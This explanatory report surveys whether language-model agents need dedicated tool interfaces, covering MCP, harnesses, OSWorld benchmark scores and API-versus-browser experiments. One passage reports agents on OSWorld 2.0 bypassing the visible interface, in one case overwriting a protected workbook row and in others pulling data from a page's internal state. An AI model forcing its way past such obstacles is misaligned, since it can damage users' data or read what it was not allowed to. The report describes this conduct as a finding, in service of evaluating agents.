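# Do Language-Model Agents Need Dedicated Tool Interfaces to Use the Web and Computers?

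## What can an agent act through, and what would it mean to need a dedicated interface?

A language-model agent is a language model that repeatedly observes the state of a computer or website and chooses an action until it has finished a task. Most of the software that agents use has windows, buttons and menus because its developers designed it for people. Much of it also has an application programming interface (API), the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs. More recently, developers have added tools specifically for language models. Many of these follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for describing tools to a model and passing the model's calls to them.

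Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). When the MCP project released the current version of the standard in July 2026, it reported close to half a billion downloads a month across its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Download counts usually include automated builds, so the figure is evidence that developers have adopted the standard, but not much evidence that agents need it. Whether they do depends on what else an agent can act through and on what "need" means.

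### The agent loop and the harness

A model operates a computer only through an application. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Computer use tool*, describes the cycle. The application sends the model a task and a list of possible actions, and the model replies with a structured request, such as to click at a certain point. The application carries out the click on a machine it controls, captures the result and sends it back. The model then either requests another action or answers in plain text, which ends the cycle. Anthropic calls the part that repeats without user input the "agent loop".

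Researchers call the software around the model the harness. It passes observations to the model, carries out the model's actions and manages the model's context, meaning the text and images available to the model at each step. Part of what looks like the model's skill or clumsiness comes from the harness. For example, a model may send a single batch of actions to click on a field, type into it and take a screenshot. If the click fails, the text could go into the wrong place, so Anthropic tells developers to stop there and report the remaining actions as not executed. OpenAI warns developers that continuing a conversation with the model does not restore the browser session or its login, which the harness has to keep alive separately. A comparison of two interfaces therefore has to keep the harness the same, or it will measure the effects of both.

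### Four ways to open an issue

Opening an issue on GitHub, a site where programmers keep code repositories, is a small task that an agent can do in at least four ways with the same result. An issue is a numbered note, with a title and a body, that reports a bug or asks for a change.

A screen agent receives a picture of the display and emits mouse and keyboard actions. Papers also call it a GUI (graphical user interface) agent or a computer-use agent. Anthropic's toolset gives the model 17 operations, including `screenshot`, `left_click`, `type` and `zoom`, and a click consists of little more than a pair of coordinates such as [512, 742]. To open the issue, the model finds the button for a new issue in the picture, clicks it, looks at the screen again, clicks in the title field, types a title, fills in the body the same way and clicks the submit button. A click may return only "OK", so unless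 the harness automatically attaches a new screenshot, the model has to request one to find out whether anything happened. None of the 17 operations is specific to issues or GitHub, and they would work just as well for a spreadsheet.

A browser agent works on web pages through a browser that the harness controls, and it can read the page as text. The text usually comes from the accessibility tree, which Cloudflare (2026) defines as the browser's structured view of a rendered page: the roles, names, states and values of its elements, and how they nest. Browsers keep this tree for assistive software such as screen readers. In Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, the harness tags every element, so the form for a new issue might reach the model as lines like `textbox "Title" [ref_3]` and `button "Create" [ref_5]`. To click the title box, the model gives the tag `ref_3`, and the harness looks up the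 element. The tag still works after a layout shift that would make pixel coordinates miss, but it expires when the page changes substantially, and the model then has to read the page again. Some content, such as drawings on a canvas or a remote desktop inside the page, has no useful entry in the tree. The model then falls back on screenshots and coordinates, so the boundary between a browser agent and a screen agent is not sharp.

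A terminal agent reads text and writes shell commands and code. GitHub offers a command-line interface (CLI), a program operated by typing, and its manual page *gh issue create* shows how to create an issue in one line: `gh issue create --title "I found a bug" --body "Nothing works"`. The command returns printed text and an exit code, a number that reports how the command ended. The manual page lists 0 for success, 1 for an error, 2 for a cancelled command and 4 for missing authentication, so the agent can tell missing authentication from other failures.

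The agent can also skip the command and write the API request itself. GitHub's *Getting started with the REST API* explains that a request includes a method, which specifies the type of action (POST for creating something), and a path, which identifies the resource, here `/repos/{owner}/{repo}/issues`. The reply is a structured record that includes the issue's number, state, title and body. Because the request is written in code, an agent with fifty bugs in a file can put it in a loop and open fifty issues in a single step.

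With a ready-made MCP tool, the model sees the tool in a list and calls it by name, supplying the values it needs. For example, a GitHub server might offer a tool called, say, `create_issue` that takes a repository, a title and a body. The model returns that name with the three values, and the harness forwards the call to the MCP server, the program that offers the tool. The server creates the issue, very possibly through the same API that the terminal agent would have used, and returns text or structured data with a flag for errors.

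An older division of the field has only two kinds of agent, those that call APIs and those that operate a graphical interface. *API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a calendar: one agent creates a one-hour meeting with a single call, while the other opens the web page, finds the day, fills in the fields and clicks. The paper's API agent picks from a predefined set of functions and does not write full programs, and the paper concludes that the agent can do only what those functions allow. That is a fair description of an agent with a fixed list of MCP tools, but not of an agent at a terminal, which can compose requests that nobody prepared for it. Terminal agents therefore matter a great deal to the question of whether anyone has to prepare tools.

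### How an agent finds out what it can do

To find out which tools an MCP server offers, the harness sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns one entry per tool. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a chapter of the specification, specifies that each entry contains a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which formally defines the parameters, their types and which ones the caller must supply. The chapter's example is a tool named `get_weather` with one required parameter, `location`, described as a "City name or zip code". The model calls it with the name and a value such as "New York". Tool definitions had the same three parts in the first version, Model Context Protocol (2024). The 2026 version mostly changes how the harness and server communicate. For example, requests no longer depend on a session, and servers now attach to each list a hint about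 how long the harness may store it.

The specification also separates two kinds of failure. A call to a tool that does not exist produces a protocol error, which a model can seldom fix. A call with an invalid value returns an ordinary result with an error flag and an explanation, for example that a departure date must be in the future, so the model can correct the value and try again. A well-made web form also explains such errors, but a screen agent has to notice the message on the page.

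The harness normally places the tool entries in the model's context, where they use tokens, the fragments of text by which providers measure and bill a model's work. The entries form a tool catalogue, the fixed list of ready-made operations that the agent may call. If the catalogue has a tool for creating issues but none for pinning one to the top of the list, an agent with no other way to act cannot pin an issue, however capable the model. Coverage is the share of what a task requires that the available tools can do.

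A CLI doesn't automatically give an agent a list of its commands, so the agent has to know a command from its training or look it up, usually by running it with `--help` or reading its manual. GitHub's *gh-issue-create* gives a synopsis and a short explanation of each option, which serves the same purpose as an MCP description in a looser format. But it is written for people. For example, according to the entry for `--body`, the command prompts for a body if the user leaves the option out. This suits a person at a keyboard but can leave an agent waiting at a prompt it did not expect.

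Developers can also write the help text for the agent. In *What if you don't need MCP at all?*, the programmer Mario Zechner (2025) reports that he wrote a few small scripts that start a browser, open a page, run code in it and take a screenshot, and described them in a short README file. His agent reads the file when it needs a browser and runs the scripts from the shell. This is one developer's account of his own web development and data collection, so it shows only that the arrangement works for him. Instructions or commands packaged in this way for one application and given to an agent are now called skills.

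### Why "MCP or a browser" is not a clean choice

Zechner offered his scripts as a replacement for MCP servers that provide a browser. These servers vary, which shows that MCP specifies how operations reach the model but not what the operations are. Playwright, a widely used browser automation tool, has an MCP server with more than 70 tools, including `browser_navigate`, `browser_click` and `browser_type`. In its example, the model opens a to-do list, receives the page as an accessibility tree in which the text box is tagged `e5`, and types "Buy groceries" into `e5`. An agent with this server is a browser agent, and all its actions are MCP calls.

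The same wrapper can also support screenshots. Playwright's *Vision Mode* adds clicking at coordinates for maps, image editors and other content that the tree does not cover. Playwright's makers also distribute the browser as a CLI, whose commands agents learn through skills. OpenAI instead recommends that its GPT-6 Astra model operate the screen by writing code that moves the mouse, though developers may keep the structured clicks or expose the same operations as MCP tools. Zhang and colleagues describe another mixture, in which a vendor adds a function such as `GenerateReport(startDate, endDate)` to an accounting program that has only dialog boxes. The caller uses an API, while software underneath it still works through the dialogs.

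An agent can act through general or dedicated interfaces. A general interface, such as a browser, a terminal, or a screen with mouse and keyboard, works across many services. A dedicated interface is built for programs or agents to use with a single service or application. Either kind can be provided as MCP tools or as commands.

| | As MCP tools | As commands or code |
|---|---|---|
| General | Clicking and typing in any web page through a browser server | The same browser, driven from the shell |
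| Dedicated | A tool that creates GitHub issues | `gh issue create`, or a request to GitHub's API |

The lower right-hand cell is complicated because a terminal is general, but the command and the API that the agent reaches through it are specific to GitHub. A terminal agent that succeeds without any MCP tool shows that it can do without a catalogue prepared for agents, but it still relies on an API that GitHub's engineers had already built. Screen agents and browser agents test the stronger claim that an agent can do without an API, since they can work where a service has made no provision for programs.

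### Four meanings of "need"

"Agents need dedicated interfaces" can mean that a task is impossible without one. In discussing availability, Zhang and colleagues say that an API agent can use only what developers have chosen to expose, whereas a GUI agent can in principle operate anything visible. If they are right, the claim is hard to defend for any task a person can do on a screen, and one successful run without a dedicated interface would refute it for that task. Failed runs prove much less, since a better model or harness may succeed later. The claim is most clearly true of software with neither a screen nor a reachable API, because someone has to build an interface before any agent can use it.

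More often, people who say an agent needs a dedicated interface mean that it fails too frequently without one. Zhang and colleagues expected screen agents to be less reliable, partly because layouts change and partly because errors accumulate over many small steps. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% per step, a twenty-step task succeeds about 82% of the time, while a single call succeeds 99% of the time. Real agents notice and repair some of their mistakes, so the steps aren't independent and the true loss of reliability is smaller. In their March 2025 paper, Zhang and colleagues argue from the design of the two approaches. Measuring the difference requires a matched comparison, which keeps the tasks, starting states and scoring the same and changes only the interface.

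An agent can also succeed every time and still use too many tokens or take too long. Logs record the tokens, minutes and steps that each route uses, and a fair comparison divides these totals by the number of successes, because a failed attempt accomplishes nothing, however few tokens it uses. Logs leave out the work of building a dedicated interface and keeping it up to date. That work can outweigh any saving for a job that someone does once, but it matters much less to a company that opens ten thousand issues a week and can spread it across all of them.

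The remaining sense of "need" concerns permission. An agent may be able to do something by a route that the service, the employer or the user does not allow. According to AprovanLabs' *Create an issue*, any user with pull access to a GitHub repository, roughly the right to read it, can open an issue, but the API rejects the request if the repository has issues switched off. Adding the issue to a project board through the CLI requires further authorization. An MCP server can also show each caller only the tools that the caller's permissions cover. In a browser where a person has already signed in, an agent can usually do everything that person may do, which Zhang and colleagues count as a risk of GUI agents. An agent's access therefore depends largely on how it signs in and who holds the credential, meaning the password, token or code that proves the right to act.

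Success rates don't measure whether a service permits agents. Many experiments run on private copies of websites, where nobody objects to an agent, so evidence about permission has to come from terms of service, permission settings and how live services treat automated visitors. The MCP specification requires servers to implement proper access controls, but that doesn't show that a given server does. If a company admits agents only through its own MCP server, they need that server, even if they could use the company's website without a mistake.

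## How well do agents work with only a screen, mouse and keyboard, and what do the scores measure?

If screen agents work well, they make a dedicated interface unnecessary for almost anything a person can do on a screen. In 2024 the best agent completed about one in eight tasks on OSWorld, a popular benchmark for computer use, and by August 2026 the best system completed nine in ten. But most of those tasks are short, and an agent can do many of them with little clicking. On work that takes a person an hour or more, agents still leave most tasks unfinished.

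### One step of a screen agent

To dismiss a dialog box, a screen agent first has to find the Close button in the screenshot. Researchers call this visual grounding, which means matching a description to a place on the screen. The model then writes the click and its coordinates as text, and the next screenshot shows whether the box has closed.

Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, write the model's part of this loop as *aₜ ~ π(· | q, hₜ)*. The model π chooses the action *aₜ* given the task *q* and the history *hₜ* of earlier observations and actions. Screenshots take up a lot of context, so the history can't include all of them. In their agent, the harness drops the oldest ten screenshots whenever twenty have built up, and keeps the text. The model can also send up to 16 inputs in one batch. This saves time, but the model gets a screenshot only after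 the last input, so it can't check the screen between inputs.

Two years ago the weak point was grounding, which means finding the exact place on the screen to click. Models that could describe a screenshot well often couldn't locate the elements in it precisely. Some developers worked around this with Set-of-Mark, in which software drew a numbered label on each element and the model chose a number instead of giving coordinates. Others added a separate grounding model that took a description such as "the Close button" and returned coordinates.

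Current models need neither, which Aggarwal and Welleck attribute to training. The software that draws an interface already stores each element's name and position, so researchers could pair these with screenshots to produce many training examples without labelling images by hand. Developers then built practice environments in which agents attempted whole tasks and a program checked the outcome. The same model that writes code now also writes click coordinates as ordinary text.

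ScreenSpot-Pro tests grounding alone, by asking a model to locate elements in detailed screenshots of professional software. OpenAI's September 2026 launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 92.7% for the new model, against 76.9% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 87.3% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. By OpenAI's own figures, then, Astra still misses about one in fourteen of these rather difficult targets.

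### OSWorld, from 12% to 90%

XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong, released the OSWorld benchmark in April 2024. It runs a full desktop, mainly Ubuntu Linux, inside a virtual machine. As *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) explains, each task consists of an instruction, a snapshot of the machine that fixes which files and windows are open, and a script that scores the machine's final state. In one task, the agent must make copies of the last two slides in an open presentation. Because the script checks only the final state, an agent that takes unusual steps to reach it still passes.

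The *OSWorld* project site lists 369 tasks, or 361 without the eight that involve Google Drive. It reports that people completed 72.36% of the tasks and the best model of 2024 completed 12.24%. The people were college students, and some probably had to learn unfamiliar programs. A model that scores above 72% has therefore done better than casual users, but not necessarily better than experts.

Keeping such a benchmark fair took a lot of work. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how about ten people spent roughly two months on more than 300 reported problems. Some websites had changed their layout or begun to block automated visitors. Some scoring scripts had rejected correct answers. For example, one task asked for double spacing in two paragraphs, and the result could depend on how the agent handled the empty line between them. In other tasks, the setup sent keystrokes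 to a word processor before it had finished loading. The team mostly repaired the scripts and left the task instructions unchanged where it could.

In July 2025, the best system on the repaired version, OSWorld-Verified, scored 60.76%. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results from August 2026, lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in a single run without the accessibility tree or a separate channel for code. The top system of any kind scored 90.2%.

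The rise in scores may not come entirely from better computer use. When the best scores were just under 70%, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the benchmark, with one author classifying every task and another checking a sample. They found serious errors in about 10% of tasks, and a similar share depended on live websites that could change at any time. XLANG Lab had also kept editing instructions after the 2025 overhaul, and these edits affected another tenth of the tasks. Where an edit fixed a broken task, scores could rise without any change in the agents. Because of the errors, the highest achievable score is probably close to 90%, though the exact ceiling is uncertain because some errors help the agent. In one task, the user wants to zoom out a little because the spreadsheet's cells are too big, but the checking script accepts any lower zoom level, even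 10%, which is too small to be useful.

Most of the tasks are also short. Epoch AI cites an analysis in which the median task, such as filling the background of an open image with green, takes six actions. About 12% take more than twenty. A few, such as marking a pile of multiple-choice exams and entering the results in a spreadsheet, can take over a hundred.

A pass-or-fail score also does little to help developers find out why an agent failed. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and uses language models to judge whether the agent met each one, with the judgments checked against human annotations. Claude Opus 5 scores 75.7% on this version, against 83.4% on OSWorld. The breakdown separates mistaken clicks from actions unrelated to the subgoal, which a developer would fix differently.

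### OSWorld 2.0 and its two scores

By mid-2026 the original benchmark no longer distinguished well between the strongest models. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) replaced the short tasks with 108 that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as before.

In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim. It reads the company's guidelines, finds receipts in an email account, matches them with charges at a bank, and looks up employee details in an old report. A new email may arrive halfway through and change what the claim should contain. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent is supposed to ask the user, who is played by another language model. The researchers host their own copies of the email service, the bank and 29 other websites, so unlike live sites, these stay the same and do not block the agent.

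When the agent stops, the evaluation checks the final state against an average of 27 checkpoints per task and produces two scores. Epoch AI reports full completion, also called binary accuracy, which is the percentage of tasks in which every checkpoint passes. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints that pass. For example, an agent that satisfied 20 of 27 checkpoints in every task would have a partial score of 74% and a full completion score of 0%.

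Claude Opus 4.8, the best model in the June 2026 paper, completed 20.6% of the tasks in full and got a partial score of 54.8% on the same run. In September OpenAI reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, which is also a partial score and so is comparable to the 54.8%.

Even the 54.8% and 72.6% scores aren't directly comparable. The June result covers all 108 tasks, while OpenAI used only those that work without internet access, from an August 2026 release that changed some tasks and their grading. OpenAI also reports the highest score across effort settings, which control how long the model can reason. The closest to a fair comparison is in OpenAI's table, which lists Claude Opus 5 at 70.2% on the offline subset, from a run by the benchmark's authors, 2.4 points behind Astra.

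Steel.dev, which keeps a leaderboard of reported results, warns readers against mixing releases in this way. In late November 2026 its list included these:

| Model | Full completion | Partial score | Version of the test | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | June release, all tasks | XLANG Lab and collaborators |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | 500-step run | Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark |
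| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | August release | Meta, its developer |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | August release, modified tasks and grading | Anthropic, its developer |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | 69.2% | August release, offline subset, best of three runs | Google, its developer |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 72.6% | August release, offline subset | OpenAI, its developer |

A dash means the list has no full-completion score. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) dates the next version of Astra to 17 November and gives its results on other tests.

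Full completion has clearly risen since June, to about 32% on the regular tasks and perhaps higher, but agents still leave something wrong or missing in around two tasks out of three. Whether this counts as failure depends on the job. A half-finished slide deck can save its owner an hour, but an expense claim with one wrong account code is sent back.

XLANG Lab and collaborators inspected the agents' runs and found that they usually performed individual actions well. Many of these failures happened because the agents forgot constraints from the instructions, overlooked messages that arrived during the work, guessed when they should have asked, or submitted results without checking them. Some problems do come from relying on screenshots. One booking site has a moving promotional pop-up that people close without thinking. The agent sees the close button in the screenshot and correctly decides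 to click it, but the button has moved by the time it does.

Desktop Linux is also only one setting. Ellis reports in *OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon Tasks* that agents were also well behind people on long tasks in a late November 2026 benchmark that adds Windows, macOS, phones and the web.

### Passing a screen test without much use of the screen

A benchmark that gives agents a desktop doesn't necessarily test how well they use it. Epoch AI found that an agent could do about 15% of the original OSWorld tasks with a terminal alone. One such task, installing an extension in a code editor, takes a single command. In another 30%, an agent could replace much of the clicking with scripts. For example, an agent asked to fill each blank cell in a spreadsheet with the value above can find out which file is open and edit it with a few lines of Python, and the result passes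 the same check as a spreadsheet filled in with mouse and keyboard.

Agents do take these shortcuts. Epoch AI watched Claude Sonnet 4 install Python packages for spreadsheets and use them to extract contact details from a set of documents, even though its harness had no tool for running code. A screen agent on a full desktop can always open a terminal and type commands, so it can do anything the terminal allows.

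*Towards Universal Digital Agents* (2026), a blog post from May, instead tested OSWorld-Verified on two coding agents made for the command line, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. They ran inside the test machine and received each instruction unchanged, with no special component added for controlling the screen.

| Model | As a screen agent | As a command-line agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 54.0%, in Codex |
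| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.0% | 49.9%, in Claude Code |

Command-line agents passed about half of a benchmark designed for screens, slightly more than the 45% expected from Epoch AI's estimates. The post also lists audited scores of 71.8% and 68.5% for the command-line agents, which would close most of the gap with the screen agents. But it has no audited scores for the screen agents, so only the unaudited scores can be compared directly. On those, agents with a screen scored 25 to 28 points higher.

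That estimate could be too high or too low. The command-line agents also had a different harness, so the difference isn't due to the interface alone. And an agent at a terminal can write code that takes screenshots and moves the mouse, so a pass doesn't prove that it worked without the screen. Still, the test shows that a high OSWorld score is weak evidence of skill with buttons and menus, since a model could complete much of the benchmark with little of that skill.

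Agents also do much of their work through code in OSWorld 2.0, although its designers made graphical work the centre of the benchmark. The agents receive screenshots and act by mouse and keyboard, but in the runs the researchers analysed, terminal commands made up 24.7% of actions and clicks 27.4%. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, APIs and files, while Opus 4.7 spent about 37% on programmatic work and about the same share on the visible interface.

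Both approaches led to errors. In a purchasing task, GPT-5.5 edited a workbook's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it. Opus 4.7 worked through the application and kept the workbook intact, but missed one of the approvals. The researchers also found that in about a third of tasks, the two models bypassed the visible interface, for example by pulling data out of a web page's internal state. They class this as a safety problem, since an agent that forces its way past an obstacle may damage something or read what it shouldn't. It also means that scores on a screen benchmark include some points that models earned by bypassing the screen.

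### Model, harness and interface

A score may rise because the model improved, or because its developer changed the harness (the software around the model) or the ways the model can act. In OSWorld results from July 2025, OpenAI's o3, a general reasoning model, scored between 9.1% and 23.0% on its own, depending on how many steps XLANG Lab allowed. Inside two frameworks that added planning and help with grounding, it scored 53.1% and 56.0%, more than double its highest score on its own.

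Newer models need less support, but test settings still affect their scores. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) includes runs with a limit of 150 steps, where GPT-5.5 has a partial score of 46.7% and Opus 4.7 has 20.3%. With 500 steps, they score 49.5% and 49.1%. GPT-5.5 was sending several actions per step and Opus 4.7 only one, so the 150-step limit cut Opus off long before it had finished. When the researchers let Opus 4.7 batch its actions as well, its partial score barely changed, but its full completions rose from 13.9% to 18.2%.

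*CocoaBench* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures what each kind of tool contributes by removing one kind at a time. Its 153 tasks combine looking at images, searching the web and writing code. GPT-5.4 in the paper's simple harness completed 36.6% of them with all the tools, 28.1% without web search and 23.5% without the tools for running code. Without the tools for viewing screenshots and images, it completed 36.0%, one task fewer than with all the tools.

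Vision is still useful. Without it, the agent analysed pictures in code, for instance with software that reads text from images, and it needed about 1.7 times as many output tokens on tasks that both versions solved. The authors add that the result covers only the easier third or so of the benchmark, which is all that GPT-5.4 could solve. They also ran the model in two stronger harnesses, Codex and the open-source OpenClaw, where it reached about 45%. On these tasks, a better harness raised the score more than vision did, but somewhat less than the ability to run code did.

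Developers report many of the recent scores themselves, and they choose the settings. OpenAI reports the highest score at any effort level and Google reports the best of three runs, which both favour the model. But the partial scores are mostly similar when someone else runs the test. On OSWorld 2.0, Anthropic reports 70.6% for Opus 5, and Snorkel AI measured 68.3%. OpenAI reported 62.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol at launch, and Snorkel AI measured 62.7%. Snorkel AI helped create the benchmark, so it isn't fully independent, but it has no obvious reason to favour either company. Comparing scores from different versions of the test is a bigger risk for readers than relying on developers' own figures.

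### Why long tasks are harder

If errors are independent and never repaired, an agent that succeeds at each step with probability *p* completes a task of *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*, which falls quickly as tasks grow longer. At 99% per step, the agent completes a hundred-step task about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9%, it completes the task about 90% of the time, so a gain of less than one percentage point per step is enough to turn usual failure into usual success.

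The same arithmetic may explain why one model can do well on the original OSWorld and badly on OSWorld 2.0. If each action has a 99% chance of success, all six actions in a typical OSWorld task succeed 94% of the time. Opus 4.7 averaged 318 actions per task on OSWorld 2.0 when it acted one step at a time. At the same 99% rate, a task of that length would succeed about 4% of the time (0.99³¹⁸), while Opus 4.7 completed 13.9% of tasks.

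If an agent notices and repairs a share *r* of its mistakes, the chance that a step leaves lasting damage falls from 1 − *p* to (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). An agent that gets 99% of steps right and repairs half of its mistakes gets through a hundred steps about 61% of the time. If it repairs nine out of ten, it succeeds about 90% of the time. Ignoring the extra steps that repairs take, this matches the success rate of an agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes but repairs none.

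Screen agents seem to recover from bad clicks. Claude Fable 5 located 87.3% of targets on ScreenSpot-Pro. At that accuracy, and without correcting any misses, it would get six clicks in a row right only 44% of the time, yet it passed 86.0% of OSWorld-Verified tasks. Part of the difference must be because ordinary buttons are easier to hit than the small targets in ScreenSpot-Pro. The rest is plausibly because the agent gets a new screenshot after each click, so it can see that a click missed and try again.

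Other mistakes leave nothing odd on the screen. If the agent misreads the rules for travel expenses, the form looks normal with the wrong amount in it. Some mistakes can't be repaired even when the agent notices them, such as an error in an email it has already sent. On OSWorld 2.0, recovery and repair together took up less than 7% of every model's effort. Most tasks ended incomplete, so it is unlikely that the figure was low because there was little to repair.

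The assumption that steps fail independently is the weaker of the two, because an early misunderstanding can make later steps fail and some tasks are harder than others from the first step. The OSWorld 2.0 results partly fit the formula. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none of the models in that analysis completed a task longer than 163 minutes. But the two models also failed more than three quarters of the shorter tasks, so compounding slips can't explain all the failures. Agents earned less than 30% of the available credit on 44% of the tasks that a person can finish in under half an hour. A shorter route through an API would remove many chances to misclick, but an agent that has missed the email about the new budget would still order the wrong thing.

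## Do agents do better through an API than through the pages and windows people use?

In 2024, agents that called websites' APIs completed about twice as many tasks as agents that clicked through the same sites' pages. Later experiments found smaller differences, and one from November 2026 found almost none. Because the experiments used different tasks and models, they can't show how fast the gap has shrunk. Even if an agent succeeds equally often by both routes, one may cost several times as much as the other.

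### The API advantage in 2024

*Beyond Browsing* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared browsing with API calls on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on private copies of websites. The sites include GitLab (where programmers keep code), a map, an online shop with its administration pages, and a clone of the forum site Reddit. A browser agent that read each page's accessibility tree completed 14.8% of the tasks. An agent that called the sites' APIs from Python code completed 29.2%, and an agent that could do both completed 38.9%.

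In one task, agents had to count a user's commits, or saved changes, to a project on GitLab. The browser agent logged in, found the project, opened the list of commits and started scrolling. The user's commits were far down the list, and the agent reached its 15-step limit and concluded that there were none. The API agent downloaded the list and counted the matching entries with three lines of Python.

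The API agent received the commits as data and could run code to count them, while the browser agent could do neither. The 14-point gap therefore combines the effect of the API with the effect of being able to run code.

The API agent also benefited from much preparation by the researchers. Song and colleagues looked up the official documentation for each site by hand. GitLab's API has 988 endpoints (the separate requests it accepts), and their documentation was too long to fit in the model's context, so the agent got a one-line description of each endpoint and could look up the full entry when needed. The Reddit clone had only 31 endpoints and no documentation, so the researchers gave GPT-4o the code behind them and had it write a manual. They also had to create some new endpoints. Even with this help, the API agent did worse on the Reddit clone than on GitLab. An agent on the open web would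 rarely have anyone to do this preparation for it.

Gaps in the APIs also help explain why the agent with both an API and a browser did best. The shop's API had no way to add an item to a wish list, for example, so an agent without a browser could not do this. WebArena also scores some tasks by whether the agent ends up on the right web page, which presumably favors an agent with a browser.

Song and colleagues attributed the poor browsing results partly to the models, many of which were unfamiliar with accessibility trees. If that was the main problem, better models should have needed APIs less.

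### Four ways into the same shops

*MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (Steiner, Peeters and Bizer, 2025) tested newer models on four simulated online shops. The shops list 4,421 offers for computer parts and other electronics, taken from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The 91 tasks include finding every offer for a particular processor, finding a compact keyboard that suits remote work on a laptop, and buying a product.

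The researchers gave agents four ways to use these shops. With HTML, the language web pages are written in, a browser agent clicked links and filled in forms. It read the accessibility tree and didn't use screenshots, because they had lowered its scores in earlier experiments.

With retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search engine had copied and indexed the pages of all four shops in advance. The agent searched this index instead of visiting the shops, and called ready-made functions to buy things. With MCP, each shop had its own server with tools for searching, filling a cart and checking out. Tool names and result formats differed between shops.

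NLWeb is an interface built on MCP that lets a website answer queries in ordinary language, such as "laptops under $1000 with 16GB RAM". All four shops returned answers in the same format, using a shared vocabulary for describing products.

For search tasks, the main score was F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the agent's answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct answers that the agent found. F1 is their harmonic mean:

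*F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)*

Suppose the shops have five matching offers, and the agent returns four links, three of them correct. Its precision is 0.75 and its recall is 0.60, so its F1 is 0.67. Its completion rate for the task is zero, because completion requires exactly the right set of links. For purchases, completion means the cart or order ends up as the task required.

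The researchers averaged the results over four models, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4:

| Route | Completion rate | F1 | Tokens per task | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML | 57% | 0.67 | 241,000 | $0.52 | 291 s |
| RAG | 68% | 0.77 | 47,000 | $0.10 | 50 s |
| MCP | 62% | 0.75 | 140,000 | $0.27 | 62 s |
| NLWeb | 64% | 0.76 | 71,000 | $0.10 | 53 s |

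The three alternatives scored nine points higher on average than browsing HTML. The difference in token use was larger. RAG used about a fifth as many tokens as browsing, NLWeb less than a third and MCP a little under three fifths. The browser agent took about 23 steps per task, and most of its tokens went to reading input. The MCP and NLWeb agents typically sent four to six searches, at least one for each shop.

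If we divide cost by completion rate, a completed task cost about 91 cents through web pages, 44 cents through MCP and around 15 cents through RAG or NLWeb.

The comparison wasn't quite matched, because the agents also used different search engines. The browser agent typed words into each shop's own search box. The other agents searched an index of embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so they could find a suitable product even if the seller described it in other words. A shop could use the same search engine for its ordinary search box, which might remove some of the nine points.

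The advantage was also uneven across tasks. When the request named an exact product or specification, agents using HTML had an F1 of 0.77, while those using the alternatives had 0.90 to 0.92. The alternatives were also well ahead on purchases. But on vague requests, agents scored 0.63 with HTML and between 0.59 and 0.66 with the alternatives. Results were similarly mixed when agents had to find the cheapest suitable product.

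Vague requests depend more on the model's judgment. Steiner and colleagues examined mistakes by GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 and found that the MCP and NLWeb agents often had the right products in their search results but also returned products that did not meet the requirements. A better interface gets the model a list of keyboards sooner, but the model still has to decide which ones would suit someone who works remotely.

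### Do stronger models close the gap?

The shop experiment gives little support to the idea that stronger models need APIs less. Weighted by the number of tasks of each type, MCP's lead over HTML in F1 was roughly one point with GPT-4.1 and six points with the newer GPT-5. The lead grew mainly because GPT-5 completed only two thirds of the purchases through the web pages, while GPT-4.1 completed all of them. There were so few purchase tasks that this could be a quirk of the models or the harness, but one wouldn't expect it if better models had solved browsing.

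Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *Programming with Pixels*, found more encouraging results for screen agents. They tested the agents in a version of VS Code, a popular code editor, on 15 kinds of software engineering work, including fixing reported problems and building user interfaces. On a variety of these tasks, the screen agents came close to coding agents with specially engineered tools, and sometimes did better.

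But the specialised agents had their own harnesses, so that comparison doesn't isolate the interface. The researchers also let agents call the editor's functions directly, without going through the screen, and scores rose significantly. The agents struggled partly because they had trouble locating things on the screen. They also failed to use many of the editor's features, including some that would have made a task trivial. Of the models tested, only Claude did well.

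Programming is also a favourable test for a screen agent, because much of the work is typing text and VS Code has a built-in terminal. An agent that does well at it may still struggle with a booking site that has a calendar and a seat map.

Those models date from early 2025. *Programming with Pixels* later appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, by Aggarwal and Welleck, cites it as showing that the gap narrowed from one generation of Claude to the next, but doesn't repeat the figures. A narrower gap could still matter in practice.

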